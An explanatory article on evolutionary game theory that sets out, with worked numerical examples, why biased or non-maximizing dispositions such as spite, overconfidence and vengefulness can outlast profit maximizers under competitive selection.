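# Strategic advantages of non-maximizing dispositions under competitive selection

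## Selection, payoffs and dispositions

A non-maximizing disposition is a lasting preference, belief or fixed rule of conduct that makes an agent act differently from one that has correct beliefs and cares only about its own material success. Material success means whatever lets a kind of agent become more common, such as profit for firms, wealth for investors or offspring for animals. Since the 1970s, a growing body of theory has identified conditions under which spiteful, altruistic, overconfident or stubborn agents earn more than accurate maximizers in the same position. Economists have often supposed that competition removes such dispositions because agents who earn less lose ground to those who earn more, but this fails under these conditions. The subject spans economics, game theory and evolutionary biology. It matters particularly to economics because many economic models assume that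 firms and people maximize, and one of the main defences of that assumption relies on competition.

### The argument from competition

Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman gave this defence its classic form in the early 1950s. In Friedman's version, it does not matter whether a firm's managers act from habit, by chance or after long calculation. If their decisions happen to match those of a well-informed maximizer, the firm prospers and can expand; otherwise it loses resources and can survive only with outside money. Over time, the surviving firms will look like maximizers, so economists can model them as if they were, even if nobody in them has ever calculated a marginal cost.

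In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) doubted that "maximize profit" makes sense as an instruction when outcomes are uncertain. If one action offers a higher average return and another a narrower spread, neither is "the maximum". He argued that a firm survives by actually making a positive profit, and that to do so it only has to do better than its actual competitors. He illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still driving. They had no foresight, though an observer might credit them with it. If someone moved the petrol to another road, a different set of lucky drivers would keep going.

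An economist who knows which roads have petrol can still predict where the traffic will be. Alchian applies the same reasoning to wages. Suppose every businessman says he does not change his workforce when wages rise. After a rise, firms that happen to use less labour relative to capital will have lower costs and be more likely to survive, so the average firm will use less labour even though no firm has changed its workforce. He also warns against inferring skill from survival. If two million Parisians paired off to toss coins for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped once its players' winnings were equal again, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

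According to *One analogy can hide another* (2009), a study of Alchian's early career, evolutionary economists in the later debate praise his article for reviving their tradition, while mainstream economists value it as a defence of maximization. The mainstream reading fits Friedman's text better than Alchian's.

A version of the argument also applies to beliefs. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, cite a result by Alvaro Sandroni about a market whose traders initially differ in the accuracy of their forecasts. The accurate forecasters drive out the inaccurate ones, and the market converges to the equilibrium that correct forecasts would have produced.

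All these versions share an unstated premise, that an agent's disposition does not change what others do. In the Chicago story, the petrol stays where it is whoever is driving. A reckless traveller and a careful one on the right road both keep going, because nothing about either of them makes anyone else act differently. Alger and Weibull (2018), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, use the term "decision problem" for a situation in which each agent's payoff depends only on its own action. There the argument holds, because an agent out for its own material gain earns more than any agent that acts differently. But two firms sharing a market, or two people haggling over a price, are not in a decision problem. Heifetz and colleagues point out that in such cases a disposition affects its holder's payoff directly, through what the holder does, and indirectly, through what others do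 in response. The argument from competition counts only the direct effect.

### Payoffs, equilibrium and selection

A few terms from game theory make it possible to say what happens when the premise fails. The *material payoff* is the money, profit or offspring by which selection decides which types spread. A *disposition*, or type, is the set of lasting preferences, beliefs or decision rules that an agent brings to every interaction. Heifetz and colleagues write the goal that an agent actually pursues as

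U(x, y, τ) = π(x, y) + B(x, y, τ),

where x is the agent's own action, y the other party's action, π the material payoff and B a distortion whose strength depends on a number τ. At τ = 0 the distortion vanishes and the agent pursues material payoff alone. If B equals τ times the other party's payoff, a positive τ describes an altruist and a negative τ a spiteful agent.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of actions, one for each agent, such that neither agent could increase its own U by switching while the other's action stays fixed. Agents choose according to U, but the resulting material payoffs, π, determine which types become more common.

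In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. With Alger and Weibull's numbers, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting gives the higher payoff whatever the other agent does (4 against 2, or 1 against 0). Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium for two agents who care only about material payoff, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

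*Payoff-monotone selection* is any process in which types with higher material payoff grow relative to types with lower. The best-known example is the replicator equation. In the form that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), the share p of cooperators in a population changes at the rate

dp/dt = p(W_C − W̄)/W̄,

where W_C is the average payoff of cooperators and W̄ the average over everyone. Suppose that half of a large population always cooperates, half always defects, and they meet at random. Cooperators then average 1 and defectors 2.5. If each type's share in the next generation is proportional to its present share times its payoff, cooperators fall from 50 per cent to about 29, and a generation later to about 11. They go on falling towards zero.

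Selection can act on dispositions without genetic inheritance, and the mathematics is the same. Heifetz and colleagues mention parents who pass on their preferences through education, people who imitate the decision rules of the successful, and successful agents who take part in a larger share of all dealings.

A type is *evolutionarily stable* if, once nearly everyone has it, any rare newcomer of another type earns less on average than the residents. Defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma are evolutionarily stable because a lone cooperator among them gets 0 while they get 1. This condition is somewhat stricter than Nash equilibrium, which allows a newcomer to do as well as the residents and so spread by chance.

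So far each agent has had a fixed action, and under that assumption the old argument largely holds even in a game. Alger and Weibull note that a population playing an evolutionarily stable strategy behaves just like a population of self-interested maximizers. An opponent whose action is fixed cannot respond to anything. The result changes under the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection operates on preferences and agents choose their actions based on whom they face.

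Alger (2022), in *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, works through a case of two people fishing in the same lake. Someone who puts in effort x while the other puts in y earns (10 − y/2)x − x², so each person's effort lowers the return on the other's. Two maximizers each choose an effort of 4 and earn 16. If a maximizer instead meets a spiteful fisher, who values an outcome at his own earnings minus half of the other's, and each knows the other's preferences, the spiteful fisher works harder, at about 4.52. This makes fishing less worthwhile for the maximizer, who cuts back to about 3.87. The spiteful fisher earns about 16.02, slightly more than the 16 a maximizer would have earned in his place. He gains only because the maximizer cuts back. If the maximizer could not tell whom he faced and kept to 4, the spiteful fisher would choose 4.5 and earn only 15.75.

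The margin is tiny, and it disappears as spiteful fishers become more common. Two spiteful fishers who meet earn about 14.81 each, which is less than the 14.98 that a maximizer earns against one of them. In a large, randomly mixing population of only these two types, the spiteful share would level off at roughly 13 per cent. Maximizers would persist, but a population made up entirely of them is not stable, and the argument from competition requires that stability.

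### Three ways to miss the maximum, and four reasons it may pay

The spiteful fisher fails to maximize material payoff because he wants something else. He makes no mistakes and is fully rational by his own preferences. Another agent may want only profit but hold a false belief, like an overconfident trader who thinks his information is more precise than it is. A third may follow a fixed rule instead of making a new choice each time. Alchian's examples are conventional mark-ups, following a competitor's price and orthodox accounting ratios. He takes these to be habits that firms have copied from visibly successful ones and may keep after conditions have changed.

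A preference, a false belief and a fixed rule can all produce the same behavior. A manager who produces more than the profitable amount may love size for its own sake, may overestimate demand, or may add a tenth to last year's output every year because the firm has always done so. In formal terms, as Alger and Weibull point out, an agent programmed to one action behaves exactly like an agent whose preferences rank that action above every other, whatever the opponent does. A rival facing the extra output need not care which explanation is right. The difference matters over a longer period, because evidence can correct a false belief but does not change a preference, and a manager may keep following a rule when a sensible person with either the preference or the belief would have changed course.

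Why such an agent may still come out ahead is a separate matter, and there are four reasons that are easy to run together.

A non-maximizing disposition may benefit an agent when rivals see it and give way. In a Hawk-Dove game, for example, two agents contest a prize worth 4, and a fight leaves each with a net loss of 1. An agent who visibly always fights takes the whole prize from a self-interested opponent, because the opponent gets 0 by yielding and loses 1 by fighting.

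A bias may offset a gap between what an agent wants and what selection favours. A risk-averse investor gives up some expected return for safety, so a trader who underestimates risk may grow richer than an equally risk-averse trader who judges it correctly. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues (1991), in *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, find an effect of this kind in a model of traders who misjudge how variable returns are. Such traders can earn higher expected returns than rational investors with similar risk aversion, and with a probability close to one they eventually hold a large share of total wealth. The model assumes that they do not affect prices, which is a strong assumption for traders who hold that much wealth.

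The bias may correct another error. Frenkel, Heller and Teper (2013), in *The Endowment Effect as blessing*, pair the endowment effect, a tendency to overvalue what one already owns, with the winner's curse, a failure to allow for the fact that the other side's willingness to trade is bad news about the goods. A barterer with both biases is too attached to his own goods and too trusting about other people's, so he trades about as often as he should. In their model, payoff-monotone selection leads to a population in which the two biases cancel exactly. The doubly biased barterer beats someone with only one of the biases, but not necessarily someone with neither. The published version, *The Endowment Effect as Blessing* (Frenkel, Heller and Teper 2018), uses a different selection process, in which partly offsetting biases persist for a long time because selection is slow, even though the rational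 type earns strictly more than all the others.

Finally, others may misjudge the agent's ability. An applicant who sincerely overrates her own skill may interview so convincingly that the employer passes over a better but more modest candidate.

Only the hawk gains from commitment in the strict sense, which economists usually trace to Thomas Schelling's work of 1960. A commitment effect arises when others correctly foresee how an agent will act and change their own conduct because of it. The advantages of the small trader and the barterer do not depend on what others believe about them. The applicant's advantage does, but the employer is responding to a false estimate of her ability rather than a true forecast of her behavior. She would lose her advantage if the employer learned the truth, whereas the hawk has an advantage only as long as opponents know the truth about him. The two effects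 may be hard to distinguish in a contest, since a rival might withdraw either because he knows that the other side will fight on regardless, which is a response to commitment, or because he mistakes the other side's confidence for strength.

The distinction also determines how far each case undermines the argument from competition. An investor who wanted exactly what selection favours and judged risks correctly would do at least as well as the trader whose errors happen to offset his caution. The same goes for a barterer with no biases. Such cases show that a bias may be better than some other defect, but not that it is better than accurately maximizing material payoff. The hawk is a harder case for Alchian and Friedman, because a maximizer cannot get the hawk's payoff by deciding to act like a hawk. An opponent who can see that he is a maximizer knows that he would back down if a fight were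 certain, and so has no reason to yield to him every time.

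## Why a visible bias can raise one's own payoff

An opponent yields to the hawk because the hawk will not back down. Schelling (1956) explained in *An Essay on Bargaining* why being unable to back down can be an advantage. The essay became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

### Commitment by act and by temperament

Schelling considers bargains in which a range of prices would leave both sides better off than no deal. Within that range, each party would rather concede than lose the sale, and each knows this about the other, so nothing in the situation settles the price. A party who can no longer concede therefore has the advantage. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls getting the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it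 in practice.

His main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer would like to pay $16,000, but the seller knows he would pay more. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would refuse it. The seller can accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has only made some outcomes worse for himself, and he gets the house for less because of it.

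The bet works only if the seller sees and understands it. Otherwise, in Schelling's account, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. The seller might also find the third party and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet. And if the two sides bargain by letter, each may bind himself before learning that the other has done the same, in which case there is no sale.

A temperament can bind its owner all the time, not just for one purchase as the buyer's bet does. Schelling remarks that a sophisticated negotiator may find it hard to seem as obstinate as a truly obstinate man. He also imagines a society in which some people believe that the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding. If everyone knows who holds this belief, only the believers can make final offers, because they will keep to the words whether or not the words have any real force.

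Jack Hirshleifer applied the same reasoning to emotions in his 1987 essay *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises*, in which anger backs up threats and gratitude backs up promises. Suppose a man can take 10 from his neighbour, who could then retaliate at a cost of 3 to herself and 15 to him. Retaliating would not recover the 10, so a self-interested neighbour would not do it, and the man, foreseeing this, takes the money. If he knows that she would retaliate in a rage whatever the cost, he leaves her alone. Now suppose he can do her a favour that costs him 5 and is worth 12 to her, and he would do it if he expected 8 in return. A self-interested neighbour would keep the full 12, so he doesn't offer. If he knows that she would return the 8 out of gratitude, he does the favour, which leaves her 4 better off and him 3 better off.

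An angry person whose threat works never has to carry it out, whereas a grateful person has to repay every favour and gains only because others would not do the favours without expecting repayment.

Hirshleifer (1993), in *The Affections and the Passions*, separates such responses to what others do, which he calls passions, from affections, which are stable feelings of goodwill or ill will towards particular people. Either can induce a selfish person to cooperate, within limits. Shakespeare's King Lear is his example of benevolence that fails to do so. He adds that emotional people can survive in competition with selfish ones only if they gain in material payoff, since feeling better is not enough. An experiment in *Credible Threats* (2025) provides evidence that anger makes threats believable. Some participants could send messages to their co-players and others could not. Threats changed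 people's expectations and deterred co-players from taking advantage. They also led to more costly punishment, so outside the simple example above, a threatening temperament can reduce a person's own payoff.

### Direct and indirect effects

Rage and large bets are drastic measures, but a very slight bias can also pay. To see why, let f(τ) be the material payoff of an agent with a bias of strength τ when the other agent has no bias and knows τ. As before, x is the agent's own action and y the other's. A small increase in τ changes both actions, and the agent's payoff changes at the rate

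df/dτ = (∂π/∂x)(dx/dτ) + (∂π/∂y)(dy/dτ).

The first term is the direct effect of the bias and the second is its indirect effect. At τ = 0 the agent has already chosen the x that maximizes π, so ∂π/∂x is zero and so is the direct effect. For a small bias, the direct loss grows with the square of the bias, so a tenth of the bias does about a hundredth of the damage. The indirect effect is usually not zero, because the other agent chooses y to suit itself rather than the first agent. A small bias therefore usually changes the first agent's payoff more through the other's response than through the direct loss. If that response lowers the payoff, a small bias in the opposite direction will raise it.

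### Two firms sharing a market

A Cournot duopoly is a market in which two firms each decide how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. Let the price be 12 minus total output and let production cost nothing. If a firm produces x while its rival produces y, it earns (12 − x − y)x, and its most profitable output is (12 − y)/2. Two accurate firms each produce 4 and earn 16.

Suppose firm 1 overrates demand and believes that the price will be 15 minus total output. It then prefers to produce (15 − y)/2. If firm 2 knows this, firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 cuts back to 3. The price is 3 and firm 1 earns 18. If firm 2 had stayed at 4, the price would have been 2 and firm 1 would have earned only 12. Firm 1 therefore gains 6 from firm 2's cut, which is more than the 4 it loses by overproducing.

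| Situation | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm biased | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| Firm 1 biased by 3, firm 2 knows | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Firm 1 biased by 3, firm 2 does not know | 5.5 and 4 | 2.5 | 13.75 and 10 |
| Both biased by 2.4, both know | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |
| Only firm 2 biased by 2.4, firm 1 knows | 3.2 and 5.6 | 3.2 | 10.24 and 17.92 |

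Firm 1 would also earn a profit of 18 as a Stackelberg leader, a firm that sets its output first and leaves the rival to respond. Here it earns that profit without moving first. An accurate firm could not do this by announcing an output of 6, because if the rival believed the announcement and produced 3, the accurate firm would do better to produce 4.5 and earn 20.25. The rival can work this out, so it has no reason to believe the announcement. A firm that overrates demand by 3, however, wants to produce 6 when its rival produces 3.

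For any visible bias t, firm 1 earns 16 + 4t/3 − 2t²/9 against an accurate rival. This profit is highest at t = 3 and falls back to 16, what an accurate firm would earn, at t = 6, so a visible overestimate raises profit only if it is smaller than 6. If the bias is hidden, the rival still produces 4 and firm 1 earns 16 − t²/4, which is never more than 16. A bias of 0.1 raises profit by about 0.13 if it is visible and lowers it by 0.0025 if it is hidden.

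The rival does not always need to observe firm 1's bias directly. Suppose the same two firms meet repeatedly and take turns choosing their best output given what the other last produced. Firm 1 starts at 5.5, the rival cuts to 3.25, firm 1 rises to 5.875, and the rival falls to about 3.06. Their outputs approach 6 and 3, even though the rival has seen only firm 1's output.

With repetition, firm 1 expects a price of 6 every period and gets 3. If it learned from this, it would lose its bias and its advantage. A manager who values size for its own sake, and so counts each unit sold as worth 3 more than it brings in, would produce the same amounts without this risk. An owner who cares only about profit can gain the same advantage by hiring such a manager, since the rival responds to whoever sets the output.

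When both firms can be biased, the gains disappear and the firms face a prisoner's dilemma in which being accurate corresponds to cooperating. Each firm's best bias is 3 minus a quarter of its rival's, so in equilibrium both biases equal 2.4. Each firm then earns 11.52, compared with 16 if both were accurate. But a firm that corrected its own estimate while its rival stayed biased would earn only 10.24.

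### How general the result is

Heifetz and colleagues show that the duopoly is typical in one respect. Take a game with smooth payoffs and any family of biases indexed by a number τ, such as altruism shading into spite or optimism into pessimism. For almost every such combination, some nonzero τ earns its holder more against an unbiased opponent than τ = 0 would. It follows that if a population starts with every type present, payoff-monotone selection will not leave it with unbiased agents alone. (The growth rates must also be bounded and must not jump when the mix of types changes slightly.)

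The theorem does not specify which biases are beneficial. If slight altruism raises an agent's payoff in one game, slight spite will usually lower it there, and the reverse may hold in another game. The theorem also does not establish that biased agents take over, since it rules out only one outcome for the population.

When a list of numbers describes each game and each family of biases, "almost every" means that the exceptions take up no volume in the space of possible lists, just as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. If the theorem holds for one combination of game and biases, it also holds after small changes to that combination. The space of all smooth payoff functions has infinitely many dimensions, and ordinary volume has no natural counterpart there, so Heifetz and colleagues use a substitute called prevalence. Roughly, this means that one can start from any game and any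 family of biases, add random amounts of a few simple terms to them, and with probability one get a combination for which the theorem holds.

The proof works by counting equations. When each of two agents chooses a single number, their equilibrium solves two equations in two unknowns, because neither agent can gain by a small change in its own action. For the indirect effect to vanish, the same pair of actions would have to satisfy a third equation. Three equations in two unknowns have a common solution only by coincidence, and a slight change in payoffs removes it. So the indirect effect is generally nonzero, and a small bias in one direction or the other raises an agent's own payoff. When this is so, selection cannot drive the population towards having no bias. If it did, nearly every opponent would eventually be unbiased, and some biased type would earn more against those opponents than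 the unbiased type does. Since that biased type was present from the start, it would then be growing relative to the unbiased type, which contradicts the assumption that bias was disappearing.

The argument works for any finite number of players. It assumes that payoffs can be differentiated three times, that actions can vary continuously, and that each agent could do slightly more or slightly less at equilibrium. It also assumes that agents see one another's preferences, although Heifetz and colleagues give an example in which biases survive when agents see them with some noise.

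Phrases like "almost every game" can mislead because they describe a space of mathematical functions, and real markets and quarrels aren't random draws from that space. A class of games can have zero volume in that space and still be common in life, perhaps because people design institutions that way. An indirect effect may also be tiny even when it is not zero.

### Which bias survives

Under stronger assumptions, we can say where the population ends up. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, treat biases as moves in a second game. Each move is a type τ, and its payoff is the material payoff that agents of that type get once everyone has chosen actions. No agent chooses its type, but selection removes types as if they were bad choices. Suppose we repeatedly remove types that do worse than some other type against every remaining opponent. If only one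 type is left, selection leads the population to it from any initial mix that includes every type.

Suppose biases in the duopoly run from −4 to 4. Against any rival in this range, firm 1's best bias lies between 2 and 4, and its profit falls steadily as its bias moves away from the best one. A firm with a bias below 2, such as the accurate firm, therefore earns less than a firm with a bias of 2, whoever the rival is. Once these types have dwindled, the best bias lies between 2 and 2.5, then between 2.375 and 2.5, and the range keeps narrowing around 2.4. The accurate firms die out, which is a stronger result than the 13 per cent of spiteful fishers in the earlier example, where selection acted on only two types.

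The direction of the surviving bias is given by the product of three signs. The first is positive if more of the rival's action helps the agent and negative if it harms the agent. The second is positive if the actions are *strategic complements*, meaning that each agent wants to do more when the other does more, and negative if they are *strategic substitutes*, meaning that each wants to do less. The third is positive if a higher τ makes its holder do more and negative if it makes its holder do less. In the duopoly, a rival's output harms the firm, outputs are substitutes and optimism raises output, so the product is positive and optimists survive. For altruism the third sign is negative, because someone who cares about the rival's profit produces less. The survivors are then spiteful, which fits the case of the fishers. Where firms set prices instead of outputs, a rival's higher price helps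 and prices are complements, so the surviving bias is towards charging more.

Heifetz and colleagues work this out for agents who earn (α − by − x)x, where b measures how strongly one agent's action affects the other. The surviving bias is

τ = b²α/(4 + 2b − b²).

In the model, b lies between −1 and 1, and the duopoly is the limiting case with b = 1 and α = 12. Since b is squared in the numerator, optimists survive whether b is positive or negative, but its sign changes how their optimism affects everyone else. If b is negative, each agent's effort makes the other's more productive, as in a joint project. With b = −0.5 and α = 12, two accurate partners each put in 8 and earn 64. The surviving bias is about 1.09, and two partners who share it earn about 66.6 each. They earn more because accurate partners work too little, and each partner's optimism encourages the other to work harder. Selection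 for visible bias can thus leave a population richer or poorer than one of accurate maximizers.

### Where the indirect effect disappears

If b = 0, neither agent affects the other, and the formula gives a bias of zero. This is the decision problem to which the argument from competition applies.

An opponent's actions may also affect one's payoff a great deal without responding to one's bias. Suppose two neighbours maintain a shared garden. Each unit of work by either neighbour adds 3 to both payoffs, and doing x units subtracts x²/2 from the worker's own payoff. Each does best to put in 3 units, however much the other does. A neighbour who visibly loves gardening and puts in 4 units loses 0.5 and gets no extra help, and one who is visibly lazy gets no extra help either. An action that is best whatever the other player does is called a *dominant strategy*, and no bias can raise one's payoff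 against an opponent who has one and follows it.

The Prisoner's Dilemma is similar, but its two actions also leave no room for small adjustments. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who likes cooperation still defects against a defector unless the liking is worth more than 1, in which case the player cooperates and gets 0 instead of 1. No degree of liking raises the player's payoff against a self-interested opponent. Accurate maximizers may still be vulnerable in such games. Heifetz and colleagues cite a result by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya that shows this, but the newcomers there gain by cooperating with one another, without changing how a maximizer treats them.

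In the market above, a visible bias raises a firm's profit by a larger proportion as the number of firms grows. With ten accurate firms, each produces about 1.09 and earns about 1.19. If one of them visibly overrates demand by 5.4, it produces 6, the other nine cut their output to 0.6 each, and it earns 3.6, about three times as much as before. A visible bias can therefore be profitable even with many rivals, if the biased firm can cheaply expand to about half of total output.

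The effect fades when each firm is too small to move the price much. Let the price be 12 minus the *average* output of a hundred firms, and let producing x cost x²/2, so that each extra unit costs more than the last. An accurate firm earns about 18.18. The best visible bias is an overestimate of about 0.03, which adds about 0.0004 to the firm's profit, while an overestimate of 1 would reduce profit by about 0.46. In an anonymous market, where firms don't know whom they are competing against, even this gain disappears, because rivals cannot adjust to a bias they do not see. The theorem still holds for the hundred firms as long as they see one another's biases, but the favoured bias is so small that Friedman could treat them all as profit maximizers with almost no error.

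## Which preferences evolve when agents choose rationally

The spiteful fisher and the optimistic firm both come from the indirect evolutionary approach, a method that the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed in 1992. The analyst starts with a game in material payoffs and a list of possible types. For every pairing of types, the analyst works out what the two agents will do if each rationally pursues its own goals, and how much material payoff each will earn. The analyst then uses these earnings to find which type on the list, if any, is evolutionarily stable.

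Schelling's house buyer made his bet on purpose, but selection can favour a vengeful person who does not know that vengefulness is an advantage. Güth and Peleg (2001), in *When will payoff maximization survive?*, see this as the main difference between preference evolution and strategic commitment. They also note that most models assume an emotion has no direct downside for the person who feels it, which they find unlikely because anger is physically taxing.

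### Revenge in the ultimatum game

Güth and Yaari used the method to study reciprocity. Güth continued this work in *An Evolutionary Approach to Explaining Cooperative Behavior by Reciprocal Incentives* (1995), where he asked why people retaliate for harm when retaliation can no longer prevent it. He found that people with an urge to retaliate can be more successful than people without one.

The ultimatum game is a simple setting for this question. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive offer, so a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. People in experiments behave differently. *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) cites a survey of three studies in which 43 per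 cent of proposers offered an equal split and responders rejected more than half of the offers below a quarter of the total.

In Huck and Oechssler's simplified version of the game, the sum is 2 and the proposer offers either 1 or a small amount ε. Egoists accept either offer. Vengeful players enjoy punishing an unfair proposer enough to reject ε. They do not mind treating others unfairly, so their taste for revenge matters only when they respond.

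Suppose that ε is 0.1 and that players recognise each other's type, as Güth and Yaari assumed. A proposer then offers 0.1 to an egoist and 1 to a vengeful player. If each pair plays twice and swaps roles, the earnings as proposer and responder are:

| | Against an egoist | Against a vengeful player |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist earns | 1.9 + 0.1 = 2 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| Vengeful player earns | 1.9 + 1 = 2.9 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

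The vengeful player earns 0.9 more than an egoist would against either type of opponent, so vengeful players take over. They never have to reject an offer. On average, they end up earning no more than a population of egoists would, because two players who share a fixed sum average 2 each however they divide it.

Huck and Oechssler doubt that people can usually recognise a vengeful responder, since every responder would like to pass for one. In their model, players know only how many people of each type there are. If nine egoists and one vengeful player all play each other in both roles, vengeful players are so rare that all ten make unfair offers, keeping 1.9 and offering 0.1. Everyone would earn 18 if the vengeful player accepted these offers. He rejects all nine, which lowers his own earnings by 0.9, to 17.1, and each egoist's by 1.9, to 16.1. Selection favours him because it depends on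 relative earnings.

In this example, vengeful players multiply until at least six of the ten are vengeful. Unfair offers are then too risky, so everyone proposes an equal split and earns the same. Selection stops there, so a few egoists may remain. At the start, though, the lone vengeful player gains nothing from commitment, because nobody has changed an offer because of him. His advantage comes from belonging to a small group. With N players, he loses ε by taking revenge in each of N − 1 encounters, while each egoist loses 2 − ε by facing one more vengeful responder than he does. He earns more than the egoists if 2 − ε > ε(N − 1), that is, if N < 2/ε.

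Egoism persists in a larger population that is mostly egoistic. Huck and Oechssler extend the result by dividing the population into groups that split when they grow too big. If no group can reach 2/ε members and mutations are rare, proposers make fair offers almost all the time in the long run, however large the whole population is.

The limit on group size is severe unless the unfair offer is tiny. An offer of 0.1 out of 2 allows groups of up to 19, but an offer of a quarter of the total lowers the limit to three. The model therefore explains refusals of tiny offers better than the refusals in the experiments. Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that selection eliminates toughness from the ultimatum game if the proposer cannot directly observe that the responder will reject low offers. This agrees with what Huck and Oechssler find for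 large populations that start out egoistic. In a different bargaining game, where both sides make demands, Poulsen finds that toughness survives and can waste almost the whole surplus.

### Altruism, spite and toughness

In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) applied the method to altruism by comparing altruistic with self-interested agents. They found that the outcome depends on whether actions are strategic complements or substitutes. Altruism does well with complements, where each agent responds to more effort with more effort of its own. Alex Possajennikov and Friedel Bolle extended the model in 2000 to allow for spite and found that spite, rather than self-interest, survives in games with substitutes.

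This fits the rule of three signs. An altruist does more of an action that helps the other agent and less of one that harms it. If the actions are strategic complements, the other agent responds by moving in the same direction, which benefits the altruist in both cases. For example, two neighbours in a noise war both gain if each cares a little about the other, because each turns the music down. If the actions are strategic substitutes, the other agent moves in the opposite direction and exploits the altruist.

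For agents who earn (α − by − x)x, the game used earlier for duopolists and joint projects, Possajennikov's result gives the exact strength of the surviving preference. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, restate it. If each agent values its own payoff plus τ times the other's, the only evolutionarily stable value in the notation used here is

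τ = −b/(2 + b).

In the duopoly, where b = 1, this is −1/3. Each firm would give up 1 unit of profit to reduce its rival's profit by more than 3. Two such firms produce 4.5 each and earn 13.5 each, compared with 16 for profit maximizers. In the joint project, where b = −0.5, the stable value is +1/3. Two partners this altruistic put in 9 units of effort each and earn 67.5 each, compared with 64 for self-interested partners. They would each earn 72 if they cared about each other as much as about themselves, but selection does not produce that much altruism, because a slightly less generous partner would earn more than the others.

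Some games favour a mixture of preferences. In *Altruism and Envy in Contests*, Konrad (2002) finds that a particular combination of altruists and envious people is evolutionarily stable in contests, and that its members do better than a population of narrowly rational individuals.

*The evolutionary role of toughness in bargaining* (Heifetz and Segev, 2004) starts from evidence that people overvalue what they own and judge negotiations in their own favour. It shows that an opponent who sees that a bargainer is tough may adjust in a way that raises the tough bargainer's real payoff. For a broad class of bargaining procedures, selection therefore leads to a population of moderately tough people.

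A hypothetical sale shows why only moderate toughness is profitable. The seller has no use for a lamp, and the buyer values it at anything from $0 to $100, with every amount equally likely. The buyer knows this value and names a price, which the seller can take or refuse. A seller known to accept any price gets almost nothing. One known to refuse anything under $50 sells to half of all buyers and averages $25 per buyer. One known to refuse anything under $80 sells to only a fifth of buyers and averages $16.

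### Morality as commitment

All these preferences can look like either virtues or vices. In *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021) regard this as a point in the theory's favour. Most models of human cooperation use the Prisoner's Dilemma and explain cooperation by repeated interaction, partner choice or a population structure in which relatives tend to meet. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that repetition and population structure cannot easily explain why humans cooperate more than other primates. Hunter-gatherers are about as closely related to their group members as chimpanzees or gorillas are to theirs, and human interactions are no more repetitive than those of other primates.

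Akdeniz and van Veelen suggest that humans play different games. People make a living by planning ahead and working together, so one person often has to act before knowing what another will do. A selfish act may benefit someone at the time, yet a person known to be incapable of it may do better overall. They take this idea from the economist Robert Frank, who argued in the 1980s that moral feelings make such commitments believable. The argument doesn't depend on family ties or repeated meetings, but it does require people to know who is committed.

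Commitment can serve the common good when it allows people to trust one another. In the ultimatum game, it only helps a person secure a larger share of a fixed sum. Rejecting an offer leaves both players poorer, so it makes little sense to call rejection cooperative. A theory of commitment predicts such rejections, while models based on the Prisoner's Dilemma do not. Akdeniz and van Veelen think the theory also explains people's taste for revenge, their preoccupation with sincerity, and their interest in whether others *would* have done the same for them.

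This matches human behavior better than most models of cooperation do, but the behavior was familiar before anyone proposed the explanation. A theory that can explain both kindness and cruelty also needs to predict when each will occur. The models above do this for a given game, so it is important to know which games people faced while their preferences were evolving.

### One game and a short list of types

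A weakness of this method is that a modeller can make almost any preference evolve by choosing a suitable game and list of types. Güth and Napel (2005), in *Inequality Aversion in a Variety of Games*, compare results from a single game to a virus that spreads through a monoculture but would never have a chance in a natural ecosystem. People bring much the same character to many kinds of interactions, so a preference that helps in one may hurt in another.

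What evolves depends just as much on which types are possible. Selection in the same duopoly leads to an output of 4.8 per firm if firms differ only in optimism, and 4.5 if they differ only in spite or altruism. An optimist in the first population cuts output by half a unit when its rival adds one, whereas a spiteful firm in the second cuts by only a third of a unit, so a firm gains less by raising output against a spiteful rival.

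Güth and Napel address the first problem by studying selection across two games at once. Agents sometimes play the ultimatum game and sometimes the dictator game, in which one person divides the money and the other has no say. They differ in how much they dislike inequality, and each can see how much the other dislikes it. In the dictator game this dislike can only cost money, because it leads dictators to give some away. In the ultimatum game it raises the offers that responders receive.

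If agents can have a separate attitude for each game, they evolve to insist on a good share in the ultimatum game and to give nothing as dictators. Güth and Napel find this split implausible and also consider agents who have the same dislike of inequality in both games. The result then depends on how that dislike grows with inequality. If each further increase in inequality bothers a proposer less than the last, the dictator game has no effect on the outcome: the ultimatum game ends in a division of 75 to 25, and dictators still keep everything.

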